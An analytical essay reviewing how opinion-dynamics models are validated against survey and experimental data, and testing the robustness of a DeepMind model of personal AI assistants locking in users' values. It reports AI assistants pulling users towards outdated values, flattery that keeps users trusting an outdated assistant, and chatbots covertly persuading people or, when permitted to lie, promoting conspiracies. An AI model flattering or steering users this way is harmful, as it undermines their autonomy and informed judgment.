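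Letting agents hear several people at once also had large but opposite effects in two types of model. In Axelrod's model it protected diversity, because agents follow the majority and so ignore a lone outsider. In bounded confidence models it made consensus easier, because agents average the opinions they hear and those at the edges move inwards immediately. Whether group influence favours diversity or agreement therefore depends on how agents combine the opinions they hear.

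Network structure mattered less consistently. In Zollman's model of scientists, it made a difference mainly when research was difficult, and Flache and Macy's repaired model gave qualitatively similar results whether agents had four neighbours or 84.

All these verdicts depend on how much time a step represents. In the calculation with two clusters, consensus took about 600 steps. If people revise their opinions daily, that is less than two years, and the original prediction of lasting camps is wrong for most purposes. If they revise them monthly, it is 50 years, and the camps would outlast many of the institutions a modeller might want to study. A result that noise eventually destroys may therefore still be a good approximation for a limited period, provided the modeller can say how long a step is.

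A repaired result also applies to fewer cases than the original. Axelrod seemed to show that a preference for similar people was enough to preserve diversity. After the repair, diversity also requires that people follow the majority of their neighbours, and perhaps that their traits differ in kind rather than degree. Under bounded confidence, the camps last because random new opinions refill them as quickly as stray contacts draw them together. Anyone who uses that model to predict lasting camps needs evidence that people in the population adopt unrelated opinions often enough to maintain this balance.

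## How well do opinion models fit real opinion data?

Evidence of that kind is scarce, and a 2017 review by Flache and colleagues found far more theories than tests. They knew of no study that had measured how far apart two people's opinions must be before one stops influencing the other, or how this limit varies across a population. Nor had anyone measured how often people make exceptions to the limit, although an exception probability of 0.001 is enough to dissolve the clusters in a bounded confidence model. They concluded that the field could not reliably explain or predict opinion change in any particular setting, and that little had improved since a 2009 review found the same.

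Researchers now have more data and better tools. In their review, Starnini and colleagues describe statistical methods that use data to estimate people's confidence bounds (ε), or the distance at which repulsion begins. These methods assume that the chosen model generated the data, so they can return a value for ε even if nobody has a confidence bound. Starnini and colleagues still consider data sparse compared with the number of models, and note that social media research has concentrated on Twitter-like platforms and Reddit.

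In *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media*, Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) describe a persistent "validation gap" between models and observations. Most of the opinion models they surveyed lack systematic empirical tests. They single out one recent exception, a polarization model whose developers tested it on data from four platforms and compared it with rival models.

### Forecasting the next survey

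One direct test is to start a model from the answers to one survey and see whether it predicts the answers to the next. *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* (Moor-Smith and Carpentras, 2026) did this with four models. Two are the bounded confidence models of Deffuant and of Hegselmann and Krause. The third takes its updating rule from experimental data, and the fourth, by Duggins, combines several psychological effects, including conformity and intolerance.

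They first calibrated each model on the early waves of a survey, then entered each later wave into the model and compared its forecast with the next wave. They measured error with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that answers would have to move to turn the forecast into the real distribution.

Such an error means little on its own, so they compared it with the error of a forecast that nothing changes:

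explained variance = 1 − (model's error / error of the no-change forecast)

Suppose the no-change forecast is off by 0.04. A model that is off by 0.01 then scores 0.75, one off by 0.04 scores 0, and one off by 0.05 scores −0.25.

Before using real surveys, Moor-Smith and Carpentras checked that their procedure could identify a correct model. They used each model to generate 100 artificial histories, each with 1,000 agents and ten waves. They calibrated the same model on the first five waves, without using the original parameter values. If opinions had changed enough, the calibrated model predicted about as well as the original. For three of the models, this held even with a little added noise. The exception was the Duggins model, which is so random that 72% of its runs did worse than the no-change forecast even with the correct parameter values.

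When opinions had hardly changed, or there was a lot of noise, the calibration tended to set ε or the number of meetings close to zero. Agents then didn't influence each other, and the forecast was a copy of the previous wave.

The real data came from the European Social Survey, which has run every two years since 2002. Many answers barely changed between waves, so the researchers selected six series with larger changes:

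- attitudes to immigration in the UK,
- trust in the United Nations in Slovenia,
- satisfaction with democracy in Finland,
- trust in other people in Hungary, and
- happiness and religious belief in Portugal (two series).

Explained variance stayed around zero on all six. No model consistently beat the no-change forecast, and the calibration again tended to freeze the models.

For Deffuant's model, part of the reason may be that it preserves the population's average opinion when everyone has the same ε. If everyone's opinion rises by 0.04, the no-change forecast is off by 0.04, and no forecast with the old average can be off by less, so letting the agents influence one another cannot reduce the error and may increase it. Also, opinions in the tested models change through people's influence on one another, whereas satisfaction with democracy may respond to a scandal or a recession that affects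 everyone at once.

Moor-Smith and Carpentras warn against extending their result to all opinion models, since they tested only four. Their score also favours models that give nearly the same result in every run. If a process has several possible outcomes, a model that describes it correctly may still score badly, because only one of them happened.

The survey also samples different people in each wave, so it shows how the population changed but not which individuals changed, and sampling error adds to the apparent change. The selected series had a total change of at least 0.3, which over eleven waves is an average of 0.03 from one wave to the next. With 1,500 respondents per wave, spread evenly over an 11-point scale, two surveys of an unchanged population would differ by about 0.012. Even a perfect model would therefore score only about 0.6 on a series with the minimum change. That is still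 far above zero, but the noise may also have pushed the calibration towards freezing, as it did in the simulated tests.

The experimentally derived model failed even though data on individuals already supported its rule. A rule can therefore describe single opinion changes well and still not predict the opinions of a population.

### From an experiment to a population

Other researchers start with individuals and work upwards. In *Polarization on Social Media* (2024), Keijzer, Mäs and Flache wrote a general formula for how people respond to distant opinions and estimated it from their experiments with people recruited on Facebook. In simplified form, a reader at distance d from an opinion moves towards it by

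(α − βd) · d

Here α is the persuasiveness of the message and β is the rate at which its pull weakens with distance. If β is 0, the formula reduces to repeated averaging. If β is greater than α, readers move away from any opinion further than α/β from their own.

In their first study, 199 people in the Netherlands gave their opinions on development aid and on tax deals with multinationals before and after reading a post about each. They estimated α at about 0.21 and β at about 0.26. At these values, a reader whose opinion is 0.4 away from the post's would move 0.04 towards it, a reader 0.8 away would hardly move, and a reader at the opposite end of the scale would move 0.05 further away.

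The team then used these estimates to run 10,000 simulations of 50 agents. Polarization fell as agents heard from a wider range of others, because the encounters that drove agents apart were too few to outweigh the general attraction. This suggests that showing users more opposing views would reduce polarization.

However, the estimates are uncertain. A version of the formula without the effect of distance fitted the first study's data equally well. Posts whose moral language appealed to the values of the reader's own political side attracted readers at any distance, while posts that appealed to the other side's values could repel them. A week later, the effect of moral language was no longer clear, but opinions had, if anything, moved further towards the posts. Like the chatbot study by Teng and colleagues, this is mild evidence against a strong anchor.

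In the second study, most of the 272 participants read statements that participants in the first study had written. Their opinions did not change detectably more than those of participants who read nothing. Keijzer and colleagues used only the first study's estimates in their simulation.

The simulation may also understate the risk of polarization, because it draws new values of α and β for every encounter. If the draws are roughly normal, people who are 0.5 apart repel each other in about a quarter of their encounters, and attraction in the rest offsets this. But much of the uncertainty is about how people respond on average. If they are generally easier to repel than the estimates suggest, attraction may not offset the repulsion. Drawing the values once per run would have shown how often the simulated population polarizes for this reason. The team also did not validate the calibrated model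 against real populations.

*Validating Argument-Based Opinion Dynamics with Survey Experiments* (Banisch and Shamon, 2024) uses data on both individuals and the population. In its model, a person's opinion depends on which arguments for and against something they currently accept. People pass arguments to one another and are more likely to accept those that support their existing opinion, a tendency called biased processing.

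The data came from a survey experiment on six technologies for producing electricity. In earlier work, Banisch and Shamon had estimated the strength of biased processing from how participants' opinions changed after they read arguments. They then estimated it a second way, by finding the strength at which the simulated distribution of opinions best matched the one in the survey. The two estimates were compatible. This is better evidence than a good fit alone, because the method doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

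The model matched the survey well only after the researchers added an outside source of balanced arguments. The fit was best when this source had about as much impact as other people. The researchers calibrated its strength to the survey, which partly explains the close match. They also compared the model with opinions at a single point in time, so the test does not show whether the model can predict how opinions change.

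### Survey scales can distort opinions

All these tests treat a questionnaire answer as if it were the opinion value in the model. But nobody can observe an opinion directly, and a survey scale reliably gives only the order of people's answers. Someone who answers 8 is more favourable than someone who answers 6, but the difference between them may not equal the difference between 2 and 4. In *The psychometric house-of-mirrors* (2022), Carpentras and Quayle point out that opinion has no standard unit, and warn that distortions of the scale can substantially change a model's predictions.

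Suppose three people's true opinions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and they follow Hegselmann and Krause's rule with ε = 0.35. The person in the middle hears both of the others, and after two steps all three agree at 0.5. Now suppose the survey records the square of each opinion, giving 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64. The upper two are now 0.39 apart, so a modeller who enters these numbers with the same ε will predict lasting division, with the lower two meeting at about 0.15 and the third staying at 0.64. The modeller can't detect the distortion from the answers, because squaring keeps the three people in the same order.

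Using a finer scale than the European Social Survey's 11 points would not help much. *The sensitivity of the Deffuant model to measurement error* (2021) reports simulations in which grouping opinions into four or more points had almost no effect on predictions, whereas random noise caused errors of up to 40% and distortions caused errors of up to 80%. Distortion may be one reason the bounded confidence models failed on the survey's data.

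Researchers disagree about how general this problem is. Cantone, in *I mildly disagree that our opinions should not be averaged*, argues that the assumptions behind Carpentras and Quayle's results do not generalize. In *Distorted claims about distortions* (2025), a reply to criticism, Carpentras and Quayle maintain that many measurement systems inherently distort what they measure, and describe their central claim as a call for caution. A modeller can test whether a conclusion depends on the scale without settling this dispute, by applying several plausible distortions to the data and rerunning the model.

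Most surveys also sample people who don't know one another, so they contain little information about who influenced whom. Flache and colleagues add that social influence can exaggerate the associations in survey data. For example, if education slightly affects a political opinion and educated people talk mostly to one another, their influence on each other can widen the gap between education groups. A researcher may then wrongly attribute the whole gap to education. Studies that follow everyone in a school class or workplace can better separate the effect of social influence from that of education, but they cover only small populations.

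### Three rules that fit the same data

Even perfect measurements may not reveal which rule people follow when they update their opinions. Suppose two equally large communities have never had contact. In one, half the people start with an opinion of 0.1 and half with an opinion of 0.3. In the other, half start at 0.7 and half at 0.9. A later survey finds everyone in the first community at 0.2 and everyone in the second at 0.8.

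Repeated averaging within each community, bounded confidence with ε = 0.3, and repulsion that begins beyond a distance of 0.5 all explain this perfectly. Each rule could reach an explained variance of 1 on Moor-Smith and Carpentras's measure. A new platform then brings the two communities into contact.

| Rule | Before contact | Long after contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated averaging | 0.2 and 0.8 | Everyone at 0.5 |
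| Bounded confidence, ε = 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Repulsion | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 and 1 |

A modeller cannot use data from before the platform to decide which of these forecasts to believe, because nobody had yet met a person with very different views.

Real opinion distributions can be just as ambiguous. Flache and colleagues looked at how people in France, Germany, Sweden and the UK placed themselves on a left-right scale in 2012. The largest peak was in the centre, which suggests averaging. Smaller peaks usually appeared on either side of it, as under bounded confidence, and at the ends of the scale, as under repulsion. But the peaks at the ends could also arise because some people find extreme positions attractive in themselves.

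Flache and colleagues recommend experiments for which rival models predict clearly different outcomes. Under repulsion, for example, a group is likely to polarize if its members first meet people with very different views and only later meet like-minded ones, and less likely to if the order is reversed. Under averaging, the order should make hardly any difference. An experiment can test whether the order matters without measuring the exact difference of opinion at which repulsion begins.

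### What could happen and what will happen

Many modellers would reply that they never meant to forecast anything. Starnini and colleagues defend idealized models as a way to ask what-if questions, check whether a theory is consistent and explore which mechanisms could produce consensus or polarization. Abelson posed this kind of question when he asked what one must assume to get a divided community. Bounded confidence is one answer, whether or not it can predict the results of the next European Social Survey.

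This defence works for claims about what is possible. Bounded confidence models show that a population can stay divided even if nobody is repelled by anyone, which refutes the claim that lasting division requires hostility. A model can also rule out an explanation without any data. For example, Deffuant's model with a common ε cannot explain a change in a population's average opinion.

The defence does not apply to claims that a certain mechanism caused polarization in a particular country, or to claims about the size or timing of an effect or which policy would prevent it.

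Di Marco and colleagues take the stricter view that no model is explanatory until someone has validated it against observed behaviour. The disagreement is partly about what "explain" means. Without data, a model can explain how division could arise, but it can't show that a particular division did arise that way.

Flache and colleagues advise researchers to state in advance whether their goal is theoretical or empirical, meaning to match data. Otherwise, a modeller could present a result as a forecast and, if the forecast fails, claim it was only a thought experiment.

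### Agents run by language models

Some researchers have a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, generate each agent's behaviour instead of writing an updating rule. The modeller describes a person in words, supplies the messages the person would see and records the model's response. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed such simulations and found that their developers still paid too little attention to validation. Many developers relied only on subjective judgments of whether the agents seemed believable. Even the most rigorous tests did not adequately show that a simulation was accurate enough for its purpose.

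Larooij and Törnberg think language models may make validation harder. A modeller can read an updating rule line by line, but can hardly explain why a network with billions of parameters produced a particular answer. They point out that an agent-based model shows only that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, since other mechanisms might produce it too. With a language model, the mechanism itself is unclear. The model's training text may also describe the events the simulation is meant to reproduce. A good match could then come from memorized text, and the events would not count as new data for validation.

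Language models also tend to make members of a social group too similar to one another, and this alone could create polarization in a simulation. Suppose two parties have three members each, with opinions at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in one party and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in the other. Under Hegselmann and Krause's rule with ε = 0.25, the two moderates at 0.5 connect the parties, and all six people agree after four steps. If a language model instead places every member at their party's average, the parties stay divided because their opinions, 0.3 and 0.7, are too far apart to influence each other.

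Other evidence favours these agents. Starnini and colleagues cite work in which language models' responses correlated strongly with the results of experiments on people, although the models often exaggerated the size of the effects. Such exaggeration could add up over the many exchanges in a long simulation.

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulation results are robust by having language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They described the same strategic, payoff-maximizing player in plain prose, in a bullet list or in a table. Changing only this format shifted the rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but the same change shifted it by only 1 point in another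 company's model. Theories of cooperation don't predict any effect of prompt format, so a finding that depends on it is an artifact.

Ye and colleagues also simulated an echo chamber on a social network. Polarization depended on how strongly the network connected similar users and on which users had the most connections. This dependence is less worrying, because both features could plausibly matter among real people.

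They propose that stronger claims should require stronger checks. A simulation used only to suggest hypotheses would need modest testing, one used to support claims about causes would need more, and one used to give policy advice would need the most. Because sensitivity differs so much between language models, a modeller would have to repeat the checks after switching to a new one. A simulation that passed all the checks would still need validation.

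### A result can hold in every model and still be false

Agreement between models cannot replace validation. For example, repeated averaging, the anchored rule, bounded confidence and repulsion all imply that if a group's opinions start within 0.5 of one another, nobody in the group ever becomes more extreme than its most extreme member was at the start. This holds for any susceptibility from 0 to 1 and any ε.

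Yet Flache and colleagues cite experiments in which groups reached a consensus more extreme than most or even all of their members' initial views. The four rules make the same prediction, which is wrong for some of these groups. Models in which people exchange arguments can produce the shift because like-minded people give one another new reasons for the same side.

A model can also fit the data even if its forecast is not robust, as in the example of the two communities. Comparing the three rules in that example shows that, to choose between their forecasts, a researcher would have to measure how people respond to someone whose opinion is 0.6 away from their own.

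## Does a model of AI-driven value lock-in survive changes to its assumptions?

In July 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a model of a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. The assistants slow down changes in their users' values. The team warns that this could lead to value lock-in, in which a self-reinforcing process causes a population's values to stop changing or change too slowly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) distinguishes the lock-in of one person's preferences from that of a society's values. The DeepMind model connects the two, because the society's values lag when its members' values do.

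The core of the model is simple enough to solve by hand, so we can replace its assumptions one at a time and see which conclusions still hold.

### A user, an assistant and a moving target

The model follows three sets of values. V is what a person currently values. M is the assistant's stored picture of the person's values. E is the set of values that would work best under current conditions, which change over time, for instance when a farming society industrializes. At each step,

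V(t+1) = V(t) + w (E(t) − V(t)) + α (M(t) − V(t))

M(t+1) = M(t) + λ (V(t) − M(t))

Here w is how fast people learn from experience, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture of them. The influence strength, α, is how strongly the assistant pulls its user towards that picture. (The paper calls α "alignment strength", but notes that this is not the usual meaning of alignment.) The full simulation also includes random changes in people's values and a pull towards the average values of their social contacts.

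Suppose E moves in a straight line at speed v. After a while V and M move at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. M advances by v per step only if λ(V − M) = v, so the assistant's picture is v/λ behind the user, who is pulled back by αv/λ at every step. To keep moving at speed v, the user has to learn enough to make up for this as well:

w (E − V) = v + αv/λ

The user's lag behind E is therefore

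E − V = v (α + λ) / (λw)

At the paper's default settings (α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps of drift, compared with 20 without the assistant. It rises to 120 at α = 0.5.

Social influence doesn't change these figures if everyone faces the same E. The team proves that the pulls between people cancel out in the population's average when influence is mutual.

A long lag can do little harm if E moves slowly. By default, E moves 0.002 per step on axes that run from −1 to 1, so the assistant widens the gap between a person's values and their conditions from 0.04 to 0.08. The model measures this fit by a utility of exp(−2 · gap²), which falls from 0.997 to 0.987. At α = 0.5, the gap is 0.24 and the utility is 0.89.

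### What the simulations found

Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 users with assistants, usually for 10,000 steps. Values had 60 dimensions: 40 that everyone shared and 20 that differed between communities. As α increased, the gap between users and E grew, and users' utility fell.

The team also tested sudden changes by making E jump by 0.8 in a random direction and counting the steps until average utility was back to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer with a higher α. With α fixed at 0.4, it also took longer after larger jumps, but the curve levelled off, which the paper describes as a plateau of maladaptation. The equations suggest a less alarming explanation, that the curve flattens even if everyone recovers. The gap eventually shrinks by a constant percentage per step, so each doubling of the jump adds the same number of steps (about 75 at these settings).

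In a smaller simulation, E jumped by 1.5 at step 30. Users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α = 0.5 stayed far from E. The paper describes them as trapped, but the simulation stopped at step 150. The paper's own stability theorem implies that the effects of any single jump die away. Solving the two equations with w = 0.05 gives the following recovery times:

| α | λ | Gap left after 120 steps | Steps to close 90% of the gap |
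| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assistant | – | 0.2% | 45 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 6% | 98 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 37% | 286 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% | 93 |

Lock-in in this model is therefore a delay, and how serious it is depends on how long a step lasts, which the paper doesn't specify. The 286 steps would take five and a half years if each step is a week, or almost 24 years if each is a month, and the team warns that its model is unsuitable for periods in which new generations replace old ones.

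The last row of the table shows that a strong assistant does much less harm if it updates quickly. The team found the same pattern when it varied α and λ together, with recovery times rising sharply where α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. Other two-parameter sweeps paired α with social influence, people's learning rate or the amount of random change in people's values. The paper doesn't report varying all the inputs at once or calculating sensitivity indices.

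### Steady drift and aimless drift

The lag formula assumes that E keeps moving in one direction, but the paper describes the drift in its simulations as a random walk, in which each step goes in a new random direction. The paper treats the formula as a lower bound for this case, which is correct only if the random steps add up to overall movement at speed v.

If they don't, E keeps reversing direction, so a person who lags behind is rarely far from it. For a single user with the default settings, the typical gap (the root mean square) is then 3.2 steps of drift without the assistant and 4.3 with it, an increase of a third rather than a doubling.

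Random changes in people's values can reverse the result. At the default settings, these changes move a person by about 0.0077 per step over all 60 dimensions, almost four times as far as E moves. The assistant's picture of the user averages these changes out, so its pull steadies the user. With both kinds of randomness, the typical gap is 0.026 without the assistant and 0.021 with it. This calculation leaves out social influence, but one of the team's sweeps partly supports it, since a low α led to low utility when random changes in people's values were large.

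The paper's phrase "constant environmental drift" suggests that E kept a steady direction in the simulations. If so, the calculation doesn't contradict the team's finding that utility falls as α rises. But the finding depends on E moving in a steady direction. Industrialization might cause that kind of drift over many decades, whereas fashions might not.

### Which input matters most?

This sensitivity analysis of the lag formula uses ranges chosen for illustration. Suppose w, α and λ are independent and uniformly distributed, with w between 0.02 and 0.10, α between 0 and 0.5, and λ between 0.05 and 0.5. The lag then ranges from 10 to 550 steps of drift and averages 46. The table gives each input's first-order index (the share of the lag's variance it explains alone) and its total effect (which also includes interactions).

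| Output and ranges | People's learning rate, w | Assistant's learning rate, λ | Influence strength, α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole lag | 0.37, 0.49 | 0.26, 0.43 | 0.16, 0.31 |
| Whole lag, with α at most 0.1 | 0.82, 0.85 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.09 |
| Whole lag, with λ as low as 0.005 | 0.07, 0.25 | 0.53, 0.87 | 0.05, 0.28 |
| Extra lag due to the assistant | 0.16, 0.32 | 0.35, 0.57 | 0.22, 0.41 |

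With the original ranges, the total lag depends most on people's own learning rate, w, partly because w determines how far people would lag even without an assistant. The assistant adds a lag of αv/(λw), which depends most on λ. A researcher who wants to forecast how fast values will change should therefore start by measuring w, while a company that wants its assistant to do less harm should start with λ.

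The second row may be the most realistic if assistants have little influence in everyday use. Kalla found that eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot hardly moved opinions. He concludes that experiments probably overstate the risk when they assign people to openly persuasive conversations, because a chatbot can't force its users to have such conversations.

Those chatbots argued against the user's views, however, whereas the assistant in the model repeats views that the user held earlier. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which chatbots that tried to weaken people's political views made them less confident in those views for up to 21 days. Chatbots that tried to strengthen the views had no comparable effect. If repeating a person's old values is like strengthening a view they still hold, α may be close to zero. If the person's values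 have since changed, it may be more like arguing against their new view, which can make them less confident in it.

There is also some evidence about λ. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 AI models simulated conversations covering six months of a user's life, in which an event such as a promotion changed some of the user's preferences, often without the user saying so. The models then chose which of five replies suited the user best. All 25 were less accurate when a preference had changed, by 2.7 percentage points on average. When they chose wrongly, they picked the reply that fit the outdated preference 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly.

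This suggests that λ can be low, but the excess is small, and most of the errors were unrelated to outdated preferences. In the DeepMind model, by contrast, the assistant always forms its picture of the user by averaging the user's past values. λ may also vary with how the assistant learns of a change. When the researchers added one sentence stating the change, the accuracy of two newer models rose by 11 and 22 points, so an assistant may update quickly when told of a change and hardly at all when it has to infer one.

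### Users who ignore an outdated assistant

The three structural changes below are derived from the paper's equations but don't appear in the paper. In the first, users notice that their assistant is out of date.

In the paper, people are less likely to use their assistant when its representation of them is less accurate. The probability that they use it is exp(−5 · d²), where d is the distance between V and M. But this probability only affects their utility, so the assistant influences people who rarely use it as strongly as those who use it often.

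Suppose instead that people ignore an assistant whose picture is further than ε from their own values, as in bounded-confidence models. With steady drift, this distance is v/λ for any α. If v/λ is below ε, the lag is the same as before. If v/λ is above ε, people ignore the assistant, so their lag is v/w and α has no effect.

At the default settings, the assistant's picture is only v/λ = 0.02 away from the user, so a cut-off would make no difference unless people were extremely sensitive. The cut-off matters more for assistants that update slowly. With λ = 0.01, the distance grows to 0.2 and the original formula gives a lag of 220 steps. If ε is 0.1, however, the user ignores the assistant and lags by only 20 steps. The assistants that cause the longest lags in the original model are therefore also the ones people have most reason to ignore.

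With a cut-off, following the team's advice to update faster can also increase the lag. Suppose the cut-off distance ε is 0.05. An assistant with λ = 0.03 is 0.067 away from its user, who ignores it, and the lag is 20 steps. An assistant with λ = 0.05 is 0.04 away, close enough to influence the user, and the lag rises to 60 steps. At λ = 0.1 the lag falls to 40 steps, still above the original 20.

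After a sudden change in E, a small difference in ε can greatly affect how long recovery takes. In the example with a jump of 1.5 and α = 0.5, the assistant keeps pulling the user back, so the user never gets more than 0.113 away from the assistant's picture. With ε = 0.12, the user therefore never starts to ignore the assistant and needs 286 steps to close 90% of the gap. With ε = 0.05, the user ignores the assistant after one step and needs only 45 steps to close the same share of the gap.

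This also explains what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap, in which people keep using an assistant that holds them back. By their formula, the probability of use after this jump falls to about 71% when α is 0.1, but stays at or above 94% when α is 0.5. People keep using the stronger assistant because its influence prevents them from changing enough to notice that it is outdated.

Flattery makes such a trap harder to escape because it makes the assistant's picture seem closer to people's own than it is. The team represents flattery with an index s between 0 and 1. At s = 0.75 the distance seems half as large, so with a cut-off of ε, people would keep listening to an assistant up to 2ε away.

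### Users who stay attached to their first values

Tomašev and colleagues compare their assistant to the anchor in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, which ties people to their first opinions. The difference is that the assistant's picture moves as the user changes. People might have a fixed anchor of their own as well. Adding a pull of strength a towards their first values, V₀, gives

V(t+1) = V(t) + w (E(t) − V(t)) + α (M(t) − V(t)) + a (V₀ − V(t))

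If E moves steadily, people now follow it at only w/(w + a) of its speed, because the anchor pulls harder the further they go. The lag therefore keeps growing, by av/(w + a) per step. Starting with V₀ = E = 0, it approaches

avt/(w + a) + wv(1 + α/λ)/(w + a)²

The influence strength α appears only in the constant second part. Even a weak anchor soon matters more than the assistant:

| Assistant | Lag without an anchor | Lag after 1,000 steps with a = 0.01 |
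| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 181 |
| α = 0.1 | 40 | 194 |
| α = 0.5 | 120 | 250 |

With such an anchor, making the assistant weaker or faster would hardly help. The lag can't grow forever, because at the default speed E would cross a whole axis, from −1 to 1, in 1,000 steps.

Evidence for a fixed anchor is mixed. The chatbot study by Teng and colleagues is weak evidence against a strong anchor. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect fades at a constant rate, it loses about 3% of what remains each day and will eventually disappear, as it would with a fixed anchor. If it fell quickly and then stayed near 40%, the anchor pulls opinions only part of the way back. A single follow-up can't distinguish these two patterns.

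In one of the team's extensions, the assistant has an anchor too, because M is also pulled towards C, a fixed set of values that the developer chooses. If this pull is as strong as λ and the other settings are at their defaults, a user facing a constant E ends up halfway between E and C. The same equations imply that if E moves, the user follows at only half its speed, or at a sixth of its speed with α = 0.5. The assistant therefore does cause a permanent and growing lag for as long as the developer leaves C unchanged, and a stronger influence makes the lag worse.

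In another extension, E moves towards the population's average values at a rate κ, in addition to its outside drift, as when institutions respond to public opinion. People who lag behind E then slow it down, which the paper calls double stagnation. With κ = 0.05, E moves at half its original speed without assistants and at a third with them.

Combining this extension with a personal anchor of 0.01 eventually stops all change. E advances by the equivalent of 120 steps of drift, at which point the anchor, the pull of E on people and the pull of people on E balance. This is lock-in in the strictest sense, but it happens with or without an assistant.

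### Assistants that help people learn

With steady drift, the assistant in the paper can't help its user. It only pulls backwards, and when it acts for the user it relies on a picture that lags E even more than the user does. The paper's theorem that any increase in α does harm follows from this.

Real assistants also provide information. An extension of the model includes only the harmful side of this, by having users see a share φ of the world through the assistant's outdated picture. With φ = 0.5, the lag at the default settings rises from 40 steps to 90.

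Suppose instead that an influential assistant also helps people learn about their conditions, so that

w = w₀ + bα

where w₀ is the learning rate without the assistant and b is how much the assistant adds. The lag is then v(1 + α/λ)/(w₀ + bα). Increasing α makes it longer if b is below w₀/λ and shorter if b is above it. At the default settings this threshold is 0.5.

| Effect on learning, b | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
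| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.05 | 20 | 44 | 240 |
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 29 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 13 | 11 |

To break even, the assistant has to speed up learning by a factor of 1 + α/λ, which means doubling it at the default values. An assistant that updates five times as fast (λ = 0.5) would only have to speed up learning by 20%.

Whether assistants achieve this depends partly on what people would do without them. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots with web search. According to the UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers ran the trials, people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned almost exactly as much as those who used a search engine, even when the chatbot was told to be more persuasive. So b is close to zero for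 someone who would otherwise have searched the web, but positive for someone who would not have looked anything up.

The value of b can also be negative. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments in which chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories that the 3,996 American participants were unsure about. Chatbots that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling chatbots to give only accurate information greatly weakened their arguments for conspiracies, so the sign of b depends partly on developers' decisions.

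None of these experiments measured b itself. Knowing more about a political issue is not the same as adopting values that suit new conditions, and the effect would have to continue over many conversations.

### Which conclusions survive?

| Conclusion in the paper | What happens when the assumptions change |
| --- | --- |
| With steady drift, α doesn't affect how far the assistant's picture is behind the user | Survives all three structural changes |
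| A stronger influence increases the lag | Needs a steady direction of drift, v/λ below ε and b below w₀/λ; reverses if b is above w₀/λ |
| A faster-updating assistant reduces the lag | Holds while users listen to it; can reverse if users had been ignoring it |
| A strong assistant traps people after a sudden change | Holds as a delay; permanent only with a fixed anchor in the person or the assistant |
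| Assistants slow down institutions as well as people | Holds if institutions follow public opinion and the assistant increases the lag |
| Communities lose their distinct values | Holds if people from different communities influence one another; doesn't require AI |

The surviving conclusion in the first row has a practical consequence. Since the distance between V and M doesn't depend on α, checking how well an assistant knows someone won't show a user or a company how strongly it is holding that person back.

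The last row concerns what the paper calls normative mode collapse, one of its two main warnings. If two communities would do best at +1 and −1, and social influence is as strong as learning, the team's formula puts them at 1/3 and −1/3. Neither α nor λ appears in this result, because in a constant environment the assistant's picture of the user comes to match the user, and the pull disappears. AI adds to the effect only if assistants share a developer's fixed values. With a constitutional pull of 0.05, the communities end up at 1/4 and −1/4 instead.

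The collapse also depends on who influences whom. In another of the team's simulations, people reconnected every ten steps to the ten others whose values were closest to their own, and the communities stayed distinct.

### Is it good to move towards E?

All the paper's statements about harm assume that people are better off when their values are closer to E. The team acknowledges that this may be false, for example if society is moving towards weaker protection of human rights. The lag formula would still hold, but a longer lag would then be a benefit.

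Suppose a temporary panic moves E to a new position for 20 steps. By the end, a person without an assistant has moved 64% of the way to that position. With an assistant, they have moved 44% of the way if α = 0.1 and only 20% if α = 0.5. The assistant would slow them down just as much if the change were permanent and they needed to adapt.

Distance from E is also a poor measure of progress when institutions follow public opinion. In the example with κ = 0.05, assistants cut the speed of change from a half to a third of its original value. Yet users with assistants are only 13 steps of drift from E, compared with 40 when institutions ignore public opinion. Their utility is higher because E moves more slowly.

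This assumption also affects the remedy that Tomašev and colleagues propose, an adaptive assistant that reduces its influence when its user is far from E and restores it once the user catches up. In their simulation of a sudden change, the adaptive assistant freed users whom a fixed α of 0.8 had held back. It worked best when it also updated its picture faster, because otherwise the old picture later pulled users back.

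But an assistant can't observe E, and the team says the assistant would need a substitute. Whoever chooses the substitute decides which changes in society people should adapt to. If the substitute were something like current majority opinion, the assistant would reduce its steadying influence at the start of every panic.

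## Do separately built models of AI and human values agree, and does that count?

Three other teams have recently modelled how AI could change what a population believes, thinks or is able to do. They warn of different outcomes, including lock-in, collapse and steered opinion, and reach conflicting conclusions about whether it helps if an AI learns more from its users. Their work therefore supports the DeepMind team's warning about value lock-in less than it might seem to.

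### Counting the same evidence twice

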